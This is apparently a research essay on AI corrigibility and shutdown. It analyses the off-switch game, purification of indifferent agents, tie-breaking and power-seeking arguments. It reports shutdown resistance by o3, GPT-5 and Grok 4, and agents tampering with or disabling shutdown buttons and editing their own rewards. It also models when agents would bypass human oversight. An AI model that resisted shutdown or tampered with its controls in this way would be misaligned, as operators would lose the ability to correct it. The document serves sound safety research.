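Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a perfectly rational human, deferring is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. This result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If the robot treats a press of the off switch as a random event, deferring can at best tie with the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case to the indifference found by Soares and colleagues.

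The largest error rate the robot will accept follows from two numbers. Let B be the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good, and H the expected harm from the cases where it is bad, each weighted by its probability. If B is larger than H, acting is better than switching off, and the robot defers as long as

ε < H / (B + H)

The table applies this formula to several beliefs. The last two rows use examples from *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), in which a robot considers booking an expensive hotel for someone called Alice.

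| Robot's belief about the action's value | Act | Defer, if the human never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly +1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 70% chance of +1, 30% chance of −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 99% chance of +1, 1% chance of −1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Anywhere from −40 to 60, equally likely | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| Anywhere from −10 to 90, equally likely | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

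As the robot grows more confident that the action is good, its preference for asking people before acting weakens, approaching the indifference of a robot that is certain. A robot that keeps learning what people want may therefore become less willing to ask them.

People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a human who allows an action worth U with probability

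1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 1, the human chooses wrongly about 27% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, but only about 0.005% of the time when it is worth +10 or −10. The robot in the second row would still defer to this human, though its margin over acting would fall from 0.3 to about 0.03.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they calculate the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options as

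σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) measures how quickly the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value. A correction is a human decision against the option the robot would otherwise choose. The first term is the benefit of having a human who responds to the action's value, and the second is the loss the robot would incur if corrections were random. When σ² is zero, only the loss remains, and for a good action it equals the εu calculated above.

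### When the margin disappears

The two kinds of human error have very different effects. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, calculate the value of deferring for any belief and any pattern of mistakes, so a human can be better at recognising good actions than bad ones. Their calculation implies that deferring is better than acting when

H × P(human stops a bad action) > B × P(human stops a good action)

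The robot with a 70% chance of being right defers to a human who stops every bad action, as long as that human stops fewer than 43% of the good ones. It also defers to a human who never stops a good action, even one who catches only one bad action in a thousand. An overcautious human thus gives the robot a reason to bypass the switch. A careless human does not, but the switch then provides little protection.

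Neth argues that designers can't count on a large enough margin. In the last hotel example, the robot is 90% sure that Alice wants the booking and stops deferring once it expects her answer to mislead it more than about 1.2% of the time. A bad connection could distort what she says, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants. For any error rate above zero, a robot that is confident enough will act without asking.

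Designers might try to make the robot assume that people never give misleading answers. Neth replies that many practical tasks require an accurate understanding of human psychology, so people are unlikely to use an agent with this false assumption for critical work.

Letting the robot listen to Alice before it decides does not solve the problem, because it can value information about her wishes without being willing to let her decide. At an error rate of 2%, the robot would still expect booking to be worth about 2.8 after she refused (calculated from Neth's numbers), so it would book anyway.

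Neth accepts that a robot can reasonably ignore a refusal that is probably a mistake, if it starts with sensible beliefs. But the point of making the robot uncertain was to keep people safe without having to specify their preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial beliefs may be just as hard.

Neth points out that an agent can rationally refuse free evidence if it gives extra weight to the worst case or doubts its ability to update its beliefs correctly. Such an agent may avoid asking for information because the answer could mislead it.

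The learning method can also make a robot certain without good reason. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's utility from 30 noisy comparisons and then decided whether to defer. The robot never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate, but it sometimes did when it also tracked its uncertainty, even approximately. A reward model that gives each answer a single score resembles the robot that kept only its best estimate, however unreliable the scores are.

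Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible about the human's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also warn that if the robot can learn about the human's preferences in some other way, it may disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

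### When the human and the agent know different things

A perfectly rational human can still lack information that the agent has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

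| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Always asking therefore lowers the average payoff by 0.75 even if nobody makes a mistake.

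Full communication would solve this problem. If the assistant could tell the human which kind of code it had, the human could approve only the two good combinations, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant can report everything it has observed. But partial improvements can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, letting the human see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant stops asking about one of the two kinds of code. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which adding a single message to the assistant's vocabulary takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

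Always deferring is provably optimal if the assistant knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't, and never deferring is provably optimal if the human knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't. When both know the same things, both results apply, so the two policies tie. Acting would then be better if the human occasionally made mistakes, and deferring would be better if the assistant did.

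### What training might produce

Refinements such as trembling-hand perfection select among the equilibria of a given game. They don't explain how players come to choose one, which van Damme leaves to separate research on learning and evolution. For a trained agent, the size of a loss matters as well as whether there is one.

Suppose a human wrongly rejects one in 10,000 good proposals, each worth 1. A robot that is certain its proposals are good then loses 0.0001 per proposal by deferring. Deferring fails the trembling-hand test as clearly as it would with a loss of 0.5, but an agent in training would rarely encounter such a rejection. Errors in its learned values could easily hide a difference this small, so it might keep deferring or start acting without deferring for unrelated reasons. A margin of 0.3 should be much easier to learn, if training also gives the agent the uncertainty that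 creates it.

The off-switch game does not represent the wording of a request, so no refinement of its equilibria could have predicted how much wording mattered in experiments on language models. Thorstad discusses a test by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models learned, partway through a set of maths problems, that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind explained to three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared.

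## Checking the design when every copy has its own payoff error

Trembles are errors in players' moves. Learning also leaves errors in payoffs, which may differ between trained copies of an agent. These differences seem harmless because of a well-known theorem, which shows that players with strict preferences can, as a group, behave almost exactly like indifferent ones.

### Harsanyi's purification theorem

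In matching pennies, Even shows heads with probability one half in equilibrium only because this keeps Odd indifferent, and Odd's indifference doesn't benefit Even. Pei (2023) remarks in *Lecture 14* that this logic "sounds weird".

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a solution in 1973. A game's stated payoffs never capture everything that matters to a player. Even may have a slight urge to show heads today and tails tomorrow, which Odd cannot see. Even acts on a definite preference every time, but the choices look like coin tosses to Odd. Game theorists call this purification because it replaces one mixed strategy with a pure strategy for each possible urge.

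The theorem covers any game with finitely many players and strategies. It starts from a Nash equilibrium and adds a small random amount to each player's payoffs, under four conditions:

- Players see only their own random amounts.
- The amounts are independent from one player to another.
- They come from a continuous distribution, so exact ties have probability zero.
- The original equilibrium is regular, which roughly means that a small change in payoffs moves it only slightly.

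When the random amounts are small enough, the altered game has an equilibrium close to the original one. In it, the players almost always strictly prefer one strategy, yet they use each strategy almost exactly as often as before. This holds for every distribution that meets the conditions. Govindan, Reny and Robson later simplified the argument in *A short proof of Harsanyi's purification theorem* (2003).

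The formal test for regularity uses the equations that define the equilibrium: their matrix of derivatives must be invertible. If Even shows heads with probability x and Odd with probability y, the equations for matching pennies are

x · (4y − 2) = 0

y · (2 − 4x) = 0

At x = y = 1/2, the matrix has rows (0, 2) and (−2, 0). Its determinant is 4, so it is invertible and the equilibrium is regular. Pei notes that every equilibrium is regular in finite games with generic payoff tables.

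The theorem appears to show that indifference can still work as a safety property despite small payoff errors. If small private errors barely change the overall behaviour of indifferent players, designers might hope the same is true of agents that are only approximately indifferent about a shutdown button.

### Matching pennies with a private bonus

Suppose Even receives a private bonus of εt for showing heads, where t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Heads is then worth 2y − 1 + εt to Even, and tails is worth 1 − 2y. Even prefers heads when

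t > (2 − 4y) / ε

Odd has no bonus, so Odd mixes only if Even shows heads exactly half the time. The cut-off for t must therefore be 1/2, which gives

y = 1/2 − ε/8

If ε is 0.1, Odd shows heads 48.75% of the time. Before the bonus, this makes heads worth 0.05 less to Even than tails, a difference equal to the average bonus. Even therefore shows heads when the bonus is above average and tails when it is below. Even still shows heads half the time, although the bonus always favours heads.

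Odd remains indifferent in this version, but giving Odd a similar private bonus removes that indifference too. With ε at 0.1 for both players, Even shows heads about 51.3% of the time and Odd about 48.8%, and each almost always has a strict preference. As ε shrinks, both figures approach 50%.

### The same bonus without an opponent

Suppose a single agent can either leave its shutdown button alone or obstruct it, and both options are worth exactly the same. If obstructing carries a bonus of εt, the agent obstructs whenever t is above zero, whether ε is 0.1 or a billionth, and t is practically always above zero.

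In matching pennies, Odd's adjustment offsets the bonus. If Even showed heads more often, Odd would switch to tails and make heads a losing choice. No such adjustment happens for the lone agent, because the button does not become harder to obstruct when the agent starts to favour obstructing it.

The theorem's conditions exclude this case. If the agent obstructs with probability x, the equation for its choice is x · 0 = 0. Every x solves this equation, and its derivative is zero, so no solution is regular.

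Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, describe a similar tie in a footnote. They give a player a duplicate of its best action, with identical consequences, and attach a small random payoff to each action. The long-run proportions of the two actions depend on which random payoffs are used.

An equilibrium is "weakly purifiable" if at least one sequence of shrinking payoff errors leads to it, and "Harsanyi purifiable" if every such sequence does. For the lone agent, any rate of obstruction is weakly purifiable, because some distribution of errors would produce it, but no rate is Harsanyi purifiable. Designers who don't control the distribution of errors therefore can't predict how often their agents will obstruct the button.

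### What it would take to hold the mix in place

Operators could play the opponent's part if they responded to the agents' behaviour. In an invented example, a copy gains 1 by tampering undetected and loses 9 if an inspector catches it. Operators lose 1 whenever they inspect and 20 whenever tampering goes undetected. In equilibrium, operators inspect 10% of the time and copies tamper 5% of the time.

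Each copy now has its own payoff error, which makes tampering look better by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across copies. Operators respond by inspecting about 23% of the time, and the rate of tampering stays at 5%. The copies with the largest errors tamper, and nearly every copy has a strict preference.

This is an example of purification, but it depends on inspectors noticing tampering and responding to it. The 5% rate comes from the operators' costs (1 divided by 20) and does not depend on how well the designers balanced the agents' utilities.

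Some opponents make the problem worse. Pei's main example is a game in which two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which is better. Each gets 2 if they both choose that player's favourite, 1 if they both choose the other's, and nothing if their choices differ. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses their own favourite two-thirds of the time.

This equilibrium is regular, so the purification theorem applies. But if the second player becomes slightly more willing to give way, the first player's best reply is to insist every time, and the second player's best reply is then to give way every time. Heller (2017) observes in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that any small disturbance moves a population away from the mixed equilibrium of a coordination game. The theorem shows that a nearby equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it or stay there.

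### Strict preferences hidden in a population

When copies face a button without a responsive opponent, the distribution of their errors determines how many resist shutdown. A copy's error is how much more it values resisting than leaving the button alone. If the errors are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and resisting has no other downside, the share of copies that prefer to resist is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

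| Average error toward resistance | Share of copies that prefer to resist |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1σ | 54% |
| 0.5σ | 69% |
| σ | 84% |
| 2σ | 98% |

The share of copies that resist depends only on the ratio of μ to σ, so if better training made every error a thousand times smaller, 84% of the copies would still resist when μ equals σ.

Reducing only the differences between copies can even increase resistance. Suppose that μ is 0.1, σ is 1, and developers train each copy on the average of several independent reward models, all with the same average error. The next table compares two cases. In the first, a copy gives up nothing to tamper. In the second, it gives up 0.1 to change the chance of a press by 0.4, so it tampers only if its error exceeds 0.25, as calculated earlier.

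| Reward models averaged per copy | Standard deviation of the error | Copies that resist if tampering is free | Copies that resist if the limit is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 54% | 44% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 84% | 6.7% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% | 0.1% |

Averaging makes nearly all the copies safe when there is a penalty for tampering, because the shared error of 0.1 is within the limit. But almost every copy ends up with a slight preference for resisting if the design relies on an exact tie.

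A population of copies that splits almost evenly can look indifferent even if no single copy is. Suppose that 54% of copies resist the first time operators try to stop them. If every copy chooses at random each time, with a 54% chance of resisting, ten independent attempts would stop a given copy with a probability of 99.8%. If 54% of the copies have a fixed preference for resisting, ten attempts would stop only the 46% that stopped on the first. One trial per copy can't distinguish these cases, so developers have to test each copy repeatedly.

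The calculation also assumes that the copies' errors are independent once μ is known. Copies that run on identical weights have the same error, so they all have the same preference in the same situation. Copies fine-tuned from a common base model probably fall somewhere in between, so they offer much less variety than their number suggests. If the shared part of the error has mean zero across base models and the same standard deviation as the individual part, the fraction of copies that resist is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the shared part has three times the standard deviation, there is about a two-thirds chance that more than 90% of the copies prefer the same option.

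### When past events decide between tied options

Harsanyi's argument may not help even when copies interact with each other and so have opponents. In interactions that continue over time, players often use past events to choose between options of equal value, and small payoff errors can destroy this kind of arrangement.

To illustrate the problem, Bhaskar and colleagues use a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each period. The competitor stays out or enters, and if it enters, the store fights or accommodates it. Each competitor plays once and sees only what happened in the previous period. Suppose a competitor gains 1 if the store accommodates it, loses 1 if the store fights, and gets 0 if it stays out. The store earns 1 if nobody enters, 0 if it accommodates and −0.5 if it fights, and it discounts future payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per period.

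One equilibrium deters entry completely. The store would fight half of all entries, so competitors are indifferent about entering. They stay out unless the store accommodated someone in the previous period, in which case they enter with probability 37%. Fighting costs the store 0.5 now but lowers the chance of entry in the next period by 37 percentage points. Avoiding an entry is worth 1.5 to the store, with 1 from earnings and 0.5 from not having to fight to keep its record. The benefit of fighting is 0.9 × 0.37 × 1.5, or about 0.5, so the store is indifferent too.

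Now give each competitor a small private bonus for staying out, and the store a small private bonus for fighting. The bonuses vary independently from period to period. The equilibrium then unravels in three steps:

1. The next competitor will see only how the store responds to the current entry. Earlier events therefore make no difference to the store's choice, and because of its bonus it almost always has a single best response.
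2. The current competitor knows this, so the previous period's outcome tells it nothing useful. It too almost always has a single best action, and enters as readily after a fight as after an accommodation.
3. Fighting therefore deters nobody. If the bonuses are small, the store accommodates every entry and every competitor enters.

An arbitrarily small payoff error thus raises the rate of entry from 0% to 100%. Pei describes a similar collapse in a model where each generation can share its resources with the one before. If people remember only a limited number of past choices, a mixed equilibrium can sustain generous transfers, because those who see that their predecessor gave nothing are indifferent about giving. Once small private shocks are added to the payoffs, nobody gives anything in any equilibrium.

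Harsanyi's theorem doesn't rule out these collapses, because the equilibria aren't regular. Even in a finite game tree, generic payoffs at the ends don't guarantee regularity, because they can leave ties in the corresponding payoff table.

The same weakness would affect a scheme in which indifferent agents police each other. Suppose each agent in a sequence can report the previous one to the operators, and neither gains nor loses by reporting. An agent gains 0.1 by tampering with its button and loses 1 if the next agent reports it. If each agent reports its predecessor exactly when the predecessor tampered, an agent that tampers loses 0.9 overall, so no agent tampers.

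A small payoff error gives each agent a slight preference for reporting or for keeping quiet. If this preference doesn't depend on what the predecessor did, the agent either always reports its predecessor or never does. If agents are evenly split between the two, each expects to lose 0.5 through reports whether or not it tampers, so it tampers for the extra 0.1. The threat of being reported would deter tampering again if training gave agents a preference for reporting only predecessors that had tampered, and that preference were larger than the errors.

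### Which arrangements survive

The main theorem in the 2013 paper by Bhaskar and colleagues concerns Markov equilibria, in which players respond only to the current state of the game. The state includes whatever affects present or future payoffs, such as whose turn it is, but not past events that no longer affect payoffs. The theorem assumes that only one player moves at a time and that every player, except possibly one, has a limited life and cannot see far into the past. Under these assumptions, only Markov equilibria are even weakly purifiable.

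Mixed equilibria can survive small, independent payoff errors. Bhaskar and colleagues show that for almost all payoffs in a broad class of these games, Markov equilibria whose strategies stay the same over time are Harsanyi purifiable, including mixed ones. For example, two players who take turns to cooperate or defect can sometimes sustain cooperation by returning to it at random after a breakdown. Their strategies can depend on the other player's last move because that move still affects payoffs when they choose, which makes it part of the state.

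Behaviour that depends on irrelevant history can also survive payoff errors if the players have strict incentives. In another of the paper's examples, each player loses 1 by contributing and gains 2 if the next player contributes. Players see only the total number of contributions from the previous two players, and contribute only if that total is 2. A player who sees 2 gains 1 overall by contributing, because the next player will also see 2 and contribute. A player who sees 0 would lose 1 by contributing, because the next player would see 1 and not contribute. A player who sees 1 has a strict reason not to contribute if the most recent player probably didn't. Since no player is indifferent, sufficiently small payoff errors don't change what anyone does.

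In this example, players cooperate because they have less information. If they could see each of the previous two contributions separately, the theorem would apply, and cooperation would not survive small payoff errors.

The outcome is less clear when players move at the same time. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) studies equilibria in which each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the other player has privately observed. Economists use them to analyse situations such as secret price cuts, where firms see only their own sales and would otherwise have to track complicated beliefs about what rivals have seen. In many of these equilibria, each player keeps the other exactly indifferent between several actions.

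Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested equilibria of this kind in a game where the players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect in any single round. They studied mixed strategies that depend only on the previous round. For almost all distributions of payoff errors, no equilibrium with the same one-round memory approaches the original as the errors shrink. If players can condition on the entire history, every equilibrium in which they always give each action some probability can be approached as the errors shrink. In their 2013 paper, Bhaskar and colleagues still called it an open question whether a longer but finite memory would be enough.

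Belief-free equilibria have the advantage that players don't need accurate beliefs about each other. Heller cites a result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that these equilibria are generically the only ones that survive small changes in how players observe each other. But Heller shows that they fail when the population's behaviour changes slightly, unless they simply repeat an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players who defect whenever defection is a best reply can take over the population, and players who always defect can then replace them. Heller argues that together the two results leave constant defection as the only outcome that survives both kinds of change.

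Payoff errors also affect what one player can infer from another's mistakes. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add independent random amounts to the payoffs at the ends of a game tree. If a player who can move more than once makes an unexpected first move, the payoff error behind it may also influence that player's later moves. The other players can then no longer be confident that the later moves will follow the standard prediction, however small the errors usually are.

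Suppose the payoff errors of trained copies are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and a copy tampers when its error exceeds 0.25. Only about 0.6% of copies will tamper. If operators catch a copy tampering, it almost certainly belongs to that 0.6%. Unless its payoffs change, they should expect it to tamper again whenever tampering is at least as easy as it was the first time.

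## Working out which way a broken tie falls

When an agent's payoffs balance exactly, expected-utility theory permits any of the tied options, so it doesn't predict which one the agent will take. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that the choice of an agent kept precisely indifferent will often be undefined. A fix discussed in a footnote is to let a human decide whenever the agent is indifferent. But such an agent values shutting down exactly as much as its best alternative, so it would have to ask in every state where it could shut down, and before any action that might change the chance of shutdown, which would leave it little of the autonomy that made it worth building.

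### Exact ties in a simulated car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulates an agent that runs a factory. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each electric car and 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. A correction function that works much like the compensation term makes the agent indifferent to when the button is pressed. In one set of runs, the agent can press the button itself or permanently disable it at the third step, and Holtman varies how many cars it makes while doing so.

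| Cars made while interfering | Best action at the third step |
|---|---|
| 99% of normal output | Keep building cars |
| 100% | Keep building, press and disable all tie |
| 101% | Press and disable tie |

At 101%, the extra cars give the agent a reason to interfere, but no reason to prefer pressing the button to disabling it. The agent is also indifferent between two equally expensive new assembly lines, only one of which would obey a stop signal.

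The simulator lists every tied action instead of choosing one. Holtman needs a definite choice for a proof, and suggests taking the shortest sequence of commands and settling any remaining ties alphabetically. A higher-priority rule requires the agent to choose a tied action that leaves its reward function unchanged, if it can. Without that rule, the agent is free to rewrite its own rewards as long as it expects no change in its behaviour. For example, it is indifferent about raising the reward for electric cars from 1 to 1.5 before the press, because petrol cars still bring more reward. But if a fault later cut petrol output from 10 cars per step to 6, the original agent would keep making petrol cars (12 against 10), while the edited one would switch to electric (15 against 12).

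### Four ways to break a tie

In software, something always settles the choice. Many programs take the first of several equal options, as NumPy, a widely used numerical library, does when it looks up the position of the largest number in a list. Others choose at random among the best options. A third method, softmax sampling, gives every option some chance, according to its value Q(a) and a "temperature" T:

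P(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

Finally, rounding error may make one of the computed values larger than the rest, in which case the program never registers a tie.

Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, prevent a press, or cause one. The table shows an illustrative calculation of how often the agent prevents a press when all three options tie, and when preventing a press looks better by 0.001.

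| Method | Exact tie | Preventing looks 0.001 better |
|---|---|---|
| First on the list | Always or never, depending on the list | Always |
| Random choice among the best | 33.3% | Always |
| Softmax, T = 1 | 33.3% | 33.4% |
| Softmax, T = 0.0001 | 33.3% | 99.99% |

A designer who uses the first method can put "leave the button alone" at the top of the list. This takes no extra effort and works in every copy, but only while the computed values are exactly equal.

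Small errors barely affect a softmax agent at a high temperature, but the agent interferes with the button about two-thirds of the time with or without them. To bring that below 1% at T = 1, leaving the button alone would have to be worth about 5.3 more than either alternative. Under random choice or softmax, the chance of interference also depends on how many ways of interfering the agent knows. With nine ways to tamper and one way to leave the button alone, all tied, it would tamper 90% of the time.

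### Rounding errors in language models

In a few runs of the first version of Holtman's simulator, rounding delayed the button press by one time step. This was a timing error rather than a broken tie, but it shows that rounding alone can change what happens around a button.

Language models provide more direct evidence. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and under "greedy decoding" they always take the token with the highest score. This should produce the same answer every time, but computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives about 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1.

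In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). In bfloat16, one model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy did not vary.

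In one example, two runs of the same model on the same question diverged at a single word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Models that reason at length before answering varied most, because a different word early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

Users can't usually control these conditions. An article from Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason online language models give inconsistent answers. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

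Batching can change which token a model prefers when the top two scores are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's preferred token at 32,640 points when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The preferred token changed at 62 points, whereas processing the texts alone a second time changed nothing. At all 62, the top two scores had been less than 0.05 apart, as they were at only 4.3% of all points.

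The same batch size and text length produce the same errors each time. In one model, there were no errors for texts of 512 tokens, but they occurred at 384 tokens for some batch sizes. If an agent always took the highest-scoring option, and its scores for complying and resisting were nearly equal, it could therefore seem consistent about its shutdown button in one set-up and change its choice in another. Its choice might depend on how busy the server was, since that can affect the batch size.

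Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also trained models to widen the gap between their top two scores. In one test, this reduced the share of answers that changed with batch size from 53.8% to 38.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes occurred at gaps as large as before, so the training made near-ties rarer but did not make the model less sensitive to batch size when they occurred.

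### The order of the options

Language models also break ties in ways they have learned. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes GPT-4o, a 2024 model, choosing between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whichever option had that label. In both orders, it chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, tended to answer "B" when it had no clear preference.

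The paper interprets answering "A" in both orders as a way for a model to express indifference when it has to pick one option. It supports this by reporting that counting such answers as an even split made the models' other choices easier to predict. This is good evidence that these answers reveal little about which outcome a model values more, but it doesn't show that the model values the two equally. If GPT-4o preferred $3,100 to $3,000 but still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would have a preference gap.

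If these models were indifferent about shutdown and broke that tie as they break others, GPT-4o would comply whenever compliance was option A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would comply whenever it was option B. Swapping the two options, even for unrelated reasons, would reverse both models' choices.

An option's position can affect its score even when all the options are identical. Laya, a model that scores lists of options, gave five identical options scores that differed by up to 3.59, according to a note in its code quoted in *Maya a1* (2026). Under softmax with T = 1, a gap of 3.59 would make the highest-scoring copy about 36 times as likely as the lowest. This is probably because Laya's training scripts normally present options in their original order, which lets the model learn to prefer certain positions.

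According to *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), language models favour earlier options more as the number of options grows, even though the correct answers are spread evenly. This matters for agents that choose from long lists of tools. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. If so, an indifferent agent would be particularly susceptible to the order of its options.

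Telling a model that the user it is playing has no preference doesn't stop unrelated traits from affecting its choice. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, asked five language models to play fictional users in 477 artificial decision problems. They changed one trait, such as the user's appetite for risk, and checked whether an unrelated choice, such as the colour of a phone case, changed too. When the prompt gave the user a clear colour preference, the choice shifted noticeably in at most 3.6% of problems. When the prompt described the user as having no preference, it shifted in 38% to 76% of problems, depending on the model.

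When the choice shifted both with and without the statement of neutrality, it shifted in the same direction in 1,237 of 1,240 cases. The models' existing associations, such as a link between taking risks and bright colours, still determined the choice, even though the models could correctly report that the user had no preference. An agent whose instructions say that it doesn't care about its shutdown button might likewise be swayed by how urgent its task sounds, but choices of phone case are not enough evidence to be confident of this.

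### Moves that cannot be undone

Choosing at random between equally good options sounds neutral, and for a single reversible choice it is. It is not neutral if some of the options are permanent. Suppose an agent has 100 equally good actions at each step, chooses among them at random, and would permanently disable its button by taking one of them. The chance of this is 1% per step. Over 100 steps it is

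1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

After 500 steps, the chance that the agent has disabled the button is over 99%. The agent never prefers to disable the button, but once it has done so, no later random choice can undo this.

Shutdown may be permanent too. If another of the 100 actions causes a press, the agent has an 87% chance of either shutting itself down or becoming impossible to shut down within 100 steps, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The other 13% of such agents would still be working with a functioning button, as the designers intended for all of them.

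Repairs change the result considerably. If operators have a 20% chance per step of noticing and fixing a disabled button, it is out of order only about 5% of the time in the long run, assuming the agent doesn't also interfere with the repairs. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "take the first option", keeps the risk from accumulating as long as the list of options stays the same and the tie stays exact. Rounding errors repeat under identical conditions, but conditions keep changing over a long task, so the errors may act more like random choices.

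### Counting the ways to continue

Errors in an agent's utilities may also favour one side. Suppose that shutdown is one outcome and continuing offers n others, all exactly as good as shutdown. Learning adds an independent error to the value of each, drawn from the same continuous distribution. Every outcome is then equally likely to have the largest error, so shutdown looks best with probability

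1 / (n + 1)

Shutdown looks best half the time when there is one way to continue, 10% of the time when there are nine, and 1% of the time when there are 99. The size of the errors doesn't matter unless tampering lowers the agent's payoff, in which case small errors may be harmless.

This calculation depends on how many outcomes have errors of their own, so an assessor can't simply count the listed actions. If the 99 ways to continue fall into nine groups, and outcomes in the same group always share an error, the probability that shutting down looks best rises from 1% to 10%. If the agent distinguishes m ways of shutting down and n ways of continuing, each with its own error, the probability that a way of shutting down looks best is m/(m + n).

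Picking the largest of many noisy values also makes continuing look better than it is. If the errors are uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the best-looking of 99 ways to continue has an average error of 0.098, while shutdown's average error is zero. A compensation term calculated from the same values would cancel this exaggeration, but a fixed payoff or a separately estimated term would not.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar counting argument. It considers an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, in a fully observable world with finitely many states. If the agent could settle permanently in states other than shutdown, then for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of assigning them to states favour settling elsewhere as favour ending in shutdown.

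For example, suppose the agent can settle in shutdown or in any of three other states, and the rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. There are 24 ways to assign them, and shutdown gets the highest reward in six, or one in four, which matches the formula above for n = 3. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen while staying alive keeps thousands of end states within reach, so most reward assignments favour staying alive. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to agents that don't choose optimally.

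Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "most" here gives every assignment equal weight, whereas designers usually try to specify good rewards. This is a serious limitation for ordinary agents, but it matters less for an exact tie, because the intended values are all equal and only the errors differ. If those errors are independent and have the same distribution, every assignment of them is equally likely.

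Even then, the theorem describes where agents tend to end up, not each step they take. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that in many situations none of an agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others, so we can't predict what it will do from a general tendency to seek power.

### Are all goals that fit the training equally likely?

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the argument to trained agents. Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fitted its training perfectly. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

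Krakovna and Kramar assume that the trained agent's goal is a random draw from all the goals consistent with its training. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't reach any state it visited in training. It can shut down and collect the shutdown state's reward once, or move to one of n states that it can revisit indefinitely. Rewards are never negative, and the agent gives considerable weight to future rewards.

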